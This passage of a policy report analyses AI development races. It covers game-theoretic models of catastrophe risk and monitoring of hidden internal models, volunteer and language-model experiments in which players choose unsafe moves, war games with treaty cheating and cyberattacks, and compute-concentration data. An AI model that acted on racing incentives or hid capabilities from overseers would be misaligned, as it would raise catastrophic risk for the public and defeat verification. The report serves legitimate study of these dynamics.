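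The formula can be derived from a case in which N developers are level and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Its systems account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total hazard rises by V/N. The developer gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r. The month's head start also raises its chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this increase by the prize Π and dividing by what the developer could previously expect to have, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.

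The developer stops accelerating when cost equals gain, which happens at V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle. The hurdle multiplies r by N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. Economists call the rest an externality because it falls on others. There is no such externality in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in which skipping safety procedures endangers only the developer that skips them.

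With three developers, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month: 0.25% from ordinary impatience (r), 0.5% from the externality and 7.5% from the contest for the prize. A common rule removes the last two, because if all the developers finish a month earlier together, nobody's odds of winning change and the industry as a whole bears all the extra hazard. The hurdle under a common rule is therefore just r, about one thirty-third of the hurdle when developers race.

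| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These figures are consequences of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% for three racing developers, the 18 months and the number of companies are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The 53% and the 6% follow from those choices.

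If the race between three developers carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap in the main scenario and 69% in the milder one. Removing it after the externality closes only 39% and 20%, because the contest and the externality strengthen each other. If the risk of racing is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed.

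The best common rule is also very strict. It would stretch an 18-month takeoff to nearly six years and leave less than a thousandth of all compute for capability research. If governments would accept a delay of at most twelve months, the lowest achievable risk in the main scenario is 47%, only slightly lower than in an unregulated race between two developers.

### When each developer brings its own danger

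In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. Adding a fourth developer therefore reduces the share of the hazard that each of the other three is responsible for, which is one reason the hurdle keeps rising. This assumption isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it doesn't naturally describe the entry of a real company, which would have its own models and make its own mistakes.

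Gan also tries the alternative, in which each developer adds a fixed hazard, so a newcomer no longer dilutes anyone's responsibility. The contest's part of the hurdle then peaks at three developers. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Individual developers may therefore slow down as the field grows. Total risk still rises from one developer to five in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

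This version also largely removes the conflict with Polborn. In both models, the benefit of getting slightly ahead is proportional to (N − 1)/N², and a developer weighs that benefit against everything it would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn's most dangerous number of developers is two because he assumes that the prize is worth no more than survival. If the prize were three times as valuable as the rest of the business, as Gan assumes, the most dangerous number in Polborn's model would also be three. The models still differ on whether another developer adds its own chance of catastrophe. In Polborn's model it doesn't, because all developers face the same threshold and only the most reckless one can cross it first.

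AI developers share many methods, so some dangers may well have a common threshold. Others, such as a botched training run or a badly supervised agent, are specific to one company. Total risk can fall as more developers join only if the shared dangers matter much more than the company-specific ones.

### Open source, audits and one developer's restraint

Open source, in Gan's ideal form, slows developers to exactly the pace of the common rule without enforcement. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each developer's research also advances everyone and so raises the hazard of the whole industry. The developer weighs that entire increase against the time its research saves everyone, so the externality disappears too and the hurdle falls to r.

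Real publication would fall short of this. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and one that keeps some research private still has a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an accident, so the model leaves out Sutskever's worry about unscrupulous people using published work. The result is still useful because it shows that secrecy is part of what makes the race worthwhile, but it is not an argument for releasing today's models.

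Safety audits do much less to slow the race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each signatory gains as much from speeding up as it did before, so the hurdle is unchanged. Audits might still lead developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk for three racing developers would fall from 75% to 54%, even after they sped up in response. With the same increase and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would race harder, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement. The model doesn't account for whether auditors catch a particular dangerous system, which is a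 large part of the purpose of auditing.

Shrinking the prize can also reduce the risk. With π at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and everything else the same, the three-developer risk drops to 49%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, explores a related remedy in which developers promise to share extremely large profits.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan is less hopeful. When developers are nearly level, rivals respond to one developer's slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a developer's business, and otherwise they speed up. For three developers the threshold is three times, which is the value Gan assumes, so a small slowdown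 by one has no effect on the other two. A large one does have an effect. If one developer cut its research to the common-rule level, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction in risk is significant, but only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to try

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release a system rather than how fast they build it. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can release its product, which reveals whether it is safe, or withhold it and test it privately, which may give a misleading result. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, but the firm pays for only part of the harm. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market later.

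If private testing is perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release, and the two together would earn most by waiting. Competition can still make both release immediately. Similar technology increases this danger because if one firm's product is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too. Being first is most valuable in that case, since a rival whose product is unsafe will not be in the market to compete.

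Similarity can also have the opposite effect. When the products are identical, each firm can learn everything it needs to know about its own product from the other's release, so each prefers that the other go first. If private tests are poor, both may hold back even though they would jointly earn more by releasing. As the probability that the technology is unsafe increases, the typical outcome changes from a race to firms waiting for each other, and eventually neither would release early under any arrangement. Delays that reduce the firms' joint earnings may still benefit society. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period.

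They also identify races driven by fear of missing out, in which each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait but rushes because it expects the other to rush. They think these races may justify direct regulation, since making firms pay for more of the harm would not reliably stop them. The findings depend on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and prevent any further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

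### Hidden capabilities

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' full speed. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as that gap widens. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that their models never get ahead of safety research.

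Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and each firm would prefer that they both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better to race too. High risk deters firms from racing in this model, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because the leader alone determines how dangerous the frontier is. Slowing down therefore makes the leader safer at once, even if its rival is catching up.

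Developers now keep their strongest models for internal use, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement then gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and models become public after six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work, and the rival can't close it by racing once it finds out. At low risk, pacing can't survive even very short delays. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is shorter than a critical length, and at sufficiently high risk it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

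Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, interact repeatedly, and each keeps to the slower pace because the other would notice if it didn't. Information therefore helps when firms are already holding back, but can do harm otherwise. An evaluator could tell rivals whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how close they are to overtaking it. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so inspection can only support an agreement that firms have reached by other means.

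*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, considers firms that can stop for good but not pause. If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. The same argument applies to any number of firms, though they still go at least as far as a monopolist would. If news travels slowly, two firms may both carry on until disaster is certain. But faster news also tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When firms only partly trust each other, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, and a larger improvement can restore it.

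### Missing actors and missing dangers

Developers make nearly all the decisions in these models. Compute providers don't appear as actors, although a supplier that could cut off a reckless customer would change the game being modeled. Evaluators appear only as a way to shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Nobody steals an AI model's weights, and this omission makes having many developers look safer than it should. However, Gan's racing developers never learn from each other's safety discoveries, and rivals never expose each other's misconduct. Including shared learning and mutual scrutiny would strengthen the case for having several developers. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, so a rule that binds every developer in the model might bind only the American ones in reality.

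The most important omission is what the winner does after winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that expects its rival to become a dictator has high enmity, much as OpenAI's founders felt about DeepMind, and takes more risks to stop that from happening. But if the rival wins safely and does become a dictator, the outcome still counts as a success in the model. Gan counts only the developers' own losses, not harm to the public from a monopoly or a coup. A model that leaves out the harm from concentrated power will make mergers look better than they are.

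Gan's formula also gives less support to a merger than the table suggests. With N = 1, the externality and the contest both disappear and the hurdle is r, as it is for several developers under a common rule. In the main version of the model, both arrangements carry a 6% risk of catastrophe. A merger has an advantage if governments can't enforce the rule, or if each developer adds its own hazard, since three careful developers then create three times as much hazard as one working at the same speed. Otherwise, a common rule removes the same pressure to race and keeps several developers in place, any of which might resist or expose a winner that abused its power.

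## Experiments and war games on racing

The models in the last section assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and make it. Researchers have begun to test how people really choose by putting paid volunteers and AI specialists into simplified races. They have also run these races with language models.

### Paid volunteers in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The 340 people who finished were in their late twenties on average, and 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

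In every round, both players choose a move at the same time. A safe move takes a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half. An unsafe move also earns more points that round. If both play safe, each gets 1 point, and if both play unsafe, each gets 2. If only one plays unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

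A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything he or she earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who wins a race with a 60% maximum after playing unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. Losers keep their points however recklessly they played.

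Over a race of average length, which is nine rounds, a player can expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60% or 90%, two players who trusted each other would do far better by always playing safe. But against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player does worse by always playing safe than by always playing unsafe, though only slightly worse at 90%.

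The level of risk made little difference. After the first round, people played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They added the 10% version later, and its players played unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison. However, 69% of those players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and the difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

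Players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by their choice among six gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe moves, with the odds of one about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The link was weaker and only borderline significant in a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

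The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. When a player had just played unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone.

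### One race, round by round

The payoffs show why a player who is behind has reason to take risks. Take a race with a maximum risk of 60%, in which company A makes one unsafe move in round 2 and B plays safe until round 5:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Steps (A, B) | Points so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5, 2.0 | 3.4, 1.6 |
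| 3 | Safe | Safe | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.4, 2.6 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 4.5, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.6 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 6.0, 5.5 | 7.4, 5.6 |

Going into round 5, B is half a step behind and knows that the race may be about to end. If it does end there, the companies can expect these totals, after allowing for setbacks:

| Choice in round 5 | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
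| B (behind) plays safe | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| B (behind) plays unsafe | 49.3 | 5.6 |
| A (ahead) plays safe | 93.6 | 49.3 |
| A (ahead) plays unsafe | 81.9 | 81.6 |

B does better by playing unsafe whatever A does. If A plays safe, B's unsafe move turns a certain defeat into a tie but carries a 12% chance of a setback. If A plays unsafe, B loses either way, but playing unsafe earns it more for the round at no risk. A prefers to play safe only if B does too, because an unsafe move by B would wipe out A's lead. A can see that B does better by playing unsafe, so A plays unsafe as well. A wins the 100 points and then faces a 24% chance of losing everything.

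A bigger lead would change A's decision. If A had also played unsafe in round 3, it would be a full step ahead. B could not catch up in one round, so A would expect about 82 points from a safe move and 70 from an unsafe one, whatever B did. If the race continued, B would have more chances to close the gap, and A might have to reconsider.

B would still play unsafe in that case, because the game doesn't penalize losers for the risks they take. At a maximum of 90%, a player can even score higher by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and collects about 17 points over an average race, compared with 7 for a player who is unsafe from the start. This is unrealistic, since a real developer in second place could also cause a disaster.

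### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player game with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended far less than people's did on what the rival had just done.

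People differed much more from one another than separate runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while all the Claude Opus 5 runs fell into two of them. Some models also reacted much more sharply to the level of risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%.

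The models were very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results of a simulation like this may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

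It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The newer models probably understood the game better, but their sensible-looking moves don't prove that they did.

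For races among three, four and five companies, Pham and colleagues used only the two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself in 90 races. Adding companies had no consistent effect:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changes the payoffs and makes the prompts longer. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

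With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. With the bolder descriptions the pattern reversed, probably because the companies in front had already made many unsafe moves. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. These results are very weak evidence about whether five real developers would be more reckless than three.

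### Role-play with states, secrets and treaties

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without seeing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

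*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, although games at conferences had 20 to 60. The groups that played included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies, and about half of the games were played in Britain. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

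When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They usually left safety until late or tried to get governments to pay for it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when players had put more work into verification. Deception was common, but teams rarely prioritized auditing the companies.

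In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, even though many players knew the dangers well. The result is striking, but the offer came near the end of the game, and players faced no real consequences if the deployment went badly.

In quite a few games, the state in second place attacked the leader, often with a cyberattack, to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side feels justified in attacking because it sees the other side's success as a threat to its existence. They came to see guaranteeing other states' independence as critical to a good outcome. They considered nationalising the companies and signing international agreements the most effective way to coordinate, but few games went this way, and some of those collapsed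 when one side deceived the other.

These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they seldom give exact counts. Some of the results follow from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments struggled to keep up. When several teams finish the most advanced AI in the same turn, each rolls separately for safety, which builds the urn argument into the game. The treaty-breaking and the attacks are better evidence because the players chose them.

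RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a smaller exercise, run in three sessions, in which criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival model with few safety restrictions and open weights, which anyone could download and run. The government then lost the leverage it had in the first turn. An additional developer can therefore weaken a government's control without racing anyone.

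### From players to companies

Experiments like these can show how people respond to a set of incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers all faced the same payoffs and could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experimenters could compare their choices in a way that nobody can with real companies. Role-play lacks that control, but players can think of moves that the designers didn't expect.

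Neither method shows how a company would behave. A volunteer playing anonymously for £2 has no board to persuade, no regulator to answer to, and no customers or staff to lose over a reckless decision. Those pressures might make a company more careful. But a company also has investors who want it to win, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, whereas in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The role-players did represent companies and governments, but most were Europeans and Americans guessing how Chinese leaders would act, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confident portrayals were accurate.

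The most useful lesson for policy may be that the gap between competitors matters as well as their number. In the worked example, the leader faced one rival in both cases, but it had to gamble when it was half a step ahead and could play safe when it was a full step ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader also becomes safer as its lead grows. The experimental evidence that position matters is still weak, and a wide gap creates another danger if the losing side can attack. But anyone who proposes to reduce the number of developers should ask which ones would merge. If two laggards combined and nearly caught up with the leader, there would be one fewer competitor, but the leader would have less room to be careful.

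## Measurements of who holds compute and how far ahead the leader is

Whether a merger would narrow the gap between rivals depends on where they stand now, and their ranking depends on what is measured. Google owns the most AI chips. OpenAI probably had the most computing power available to it at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had the best publicly available model in early December 2026.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

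Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates chip ownership from manufacturers' revenue, company accounts and analysts' reports. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

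Google owned about 5 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and nearly 4 million of those came from its own TPU chips. Microsoft owned a little under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle about 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five American companies together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

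Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. That figure left out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to making up the difference, and has since added an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its data. The national shares are based on company headquarters, so an American company's data centre abroad counts as American.

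All these numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the organisation corrected its double-counting of Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, roughly as many as all Chinese companies combined owned.

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips they rent as the property of the cloud companies that supply them. Ownership therefore shows who could cut a developer off. Who can train and run large models depends on chip use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for five developers in December 2025, including SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI within Musk's SpaceX. The last two columns of this table are for a calculation below.

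| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0 | 101 |

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest range because Epoch has to guess how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and services such as search and advertising. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

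The five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. But the share available to everyone else may shrink. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely reason that the price of renting chips rose about 30% in 2026. This increase also raises costs for universities and outside evaluators.

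### An index of concentration

Economists often summarise market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and N equal firms score 10,000/N. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

The squares in the table add up to 2,219, about what 4.5 equal-sized firms would score. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five firms cannot score below 2,000, so the result mostly shows that these five were fairly evenly matched. Including Chinese and smaller developers would lower the score. The same calculation for the world's chip owners gives a lower score, between 1,250 and 1,300, because more than a quarter of the chips belong to companies outside the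 top five.

The index is more useful for comparing mergers. When two firms combine, it rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would raise it by about 1,470 points, while a merger of the two smallest developers, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, would raise it by only about 330. A competition authority would worry much more about the first merger. Someone worried about racing might prefer the first, because it would leave one developer far ahead, whereas the second would create a third contender with 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about as many as each of the top two.

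Compute is only a loose guide to who is ahead. Anthropic was third in the table, but a year later it had the best public model. By then it had also rented much more compute, including all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about half of the compute SpaceXAI had been using.

### How many developers are at the frontier

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" because entering it costs so much.

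The OECD also counts the developers at what it calls the economic frontier, meaning those that offer the cheapest model at a given level of quality. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually stays there for only a few months. A cheap model of middling quality can qualify, so eight overstates the number of developers with the most capable models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts that number at three, or "maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI.

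The relevant number of companies depends on what is being assessed. Eight suppliers give an ordinary customer plenty of choice, but most of the people who could find a secret loyalty in the most advanced models work for three or four companies.

### The lead in months

The usual way to measure a lead is to take a follower's score on some test and find out when the leader first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this in early December with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

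The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Lags at release are therefore better for comparing models, and they show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 from Meta was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo was 175.

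Other measurements of general ability give slightly longer lags. On its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

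Followers do worse on some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

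A lead of a few months can make a large practical difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute of how well models could exploit known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

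Followers can halve their lag in months while their models remain just as far behind in ability. If METR is right that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, four months now covers as much progress as eight months did then.

Downloading an open model doesn't provide the hardware needed to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it uses at least 64 processors. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, and the best for a single processor scores 23 points below. A small auditor with the weights of a near-frontier model might still have to rent a cluster to study it.

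### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these lags measure time from a model's public release. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model about three months after that model's release. If Anthropic had the model for three months before releasing it, Moonshot would be about six months behind what Anthropic could do. Moonshot may have better private models too, so the gap between the two companies' best internal systems could be larger or smaller than either figure.

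In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If so, public scores could mislead about both the size of the lead and its trend. When a leader withholds a model for safety reasons, its public score stops rising and its rivals appear to catch up. But the leader can still use the withheld model to write code and run experiments, so its actual lead may grow while the published lag shrinks.

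Developers offer some models only to chosen customers, rather than releasing them publicly or keeping them internal. The OECD warns that such selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. It also makes it harder to count rivals, because a bank with privileged access and a member of the public would disagree about which company is ahead.

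Outsiders can partly check the published figures by looking at compute, since a gigawatt of data centres is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model or serve users, and in 2025 OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and serving users. An embedded evaluator could see the internal scores directly but might not be free to publish everything it learned, as METR found at Anthropic.

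### Does the industry tend towards monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. If two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, with Q₁ + Q₂ = Q, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering everybody's questions costs another $200 million. One company could serve the market for $1.2 billion, while two companies that each trained a model would spend $2.2 billion in total.

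Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that economies of scale like these push the industry towards concentration. Some legal scholars add that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its models and attracts still more users.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a lawyer, accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that matching it six months later is cheap, as DeepSeek showed when its V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They expect this to continue because algorithms improve, so the same result takes less compute each year, and because capability follows a power law, in which each further improvement requires multiplying the compute. For example, if a model's error were proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would make errors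 only 12% larger. That 12% could still matter, since a small difference in error can decide whether a model completes a long task.

Goldstein and Salib also think user data has lost much of its importance, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. That depends on engineers building good practice environments, which a company can do without a billion users. They note that the earlier warnings of monopoly, including Korinek and Vipra's, came before reasoning models and before DeepSeek's success. The OECD published its analysis after both and still expects the risks to competition to intensify, partly because AI may help to improve itself, which would give the company with the best model an advantage in building the next one.

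In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to recent gains in capability. If algorithms matter more, a rival with fewer chips has a better chance of catching up, particularly once the ideas behind them spread. But researchers need compute to discover and test ideas, and Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A leader with more chips, more AI agents doing research and tighter secrecy could keep finding improvements before anyone else. Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposed limit on pre-training, so Anthropic had a reason to stress other sources of progress.

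Goldstein and Salib go further and suggest that some market power may be good, because the prospect of high profits attracts funding for innovation. They would leave the industry alone for now and think price controls would be especially harmful. Their position is reasonable if the public wants faster innovation, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks the leading developers are already moving too fast.

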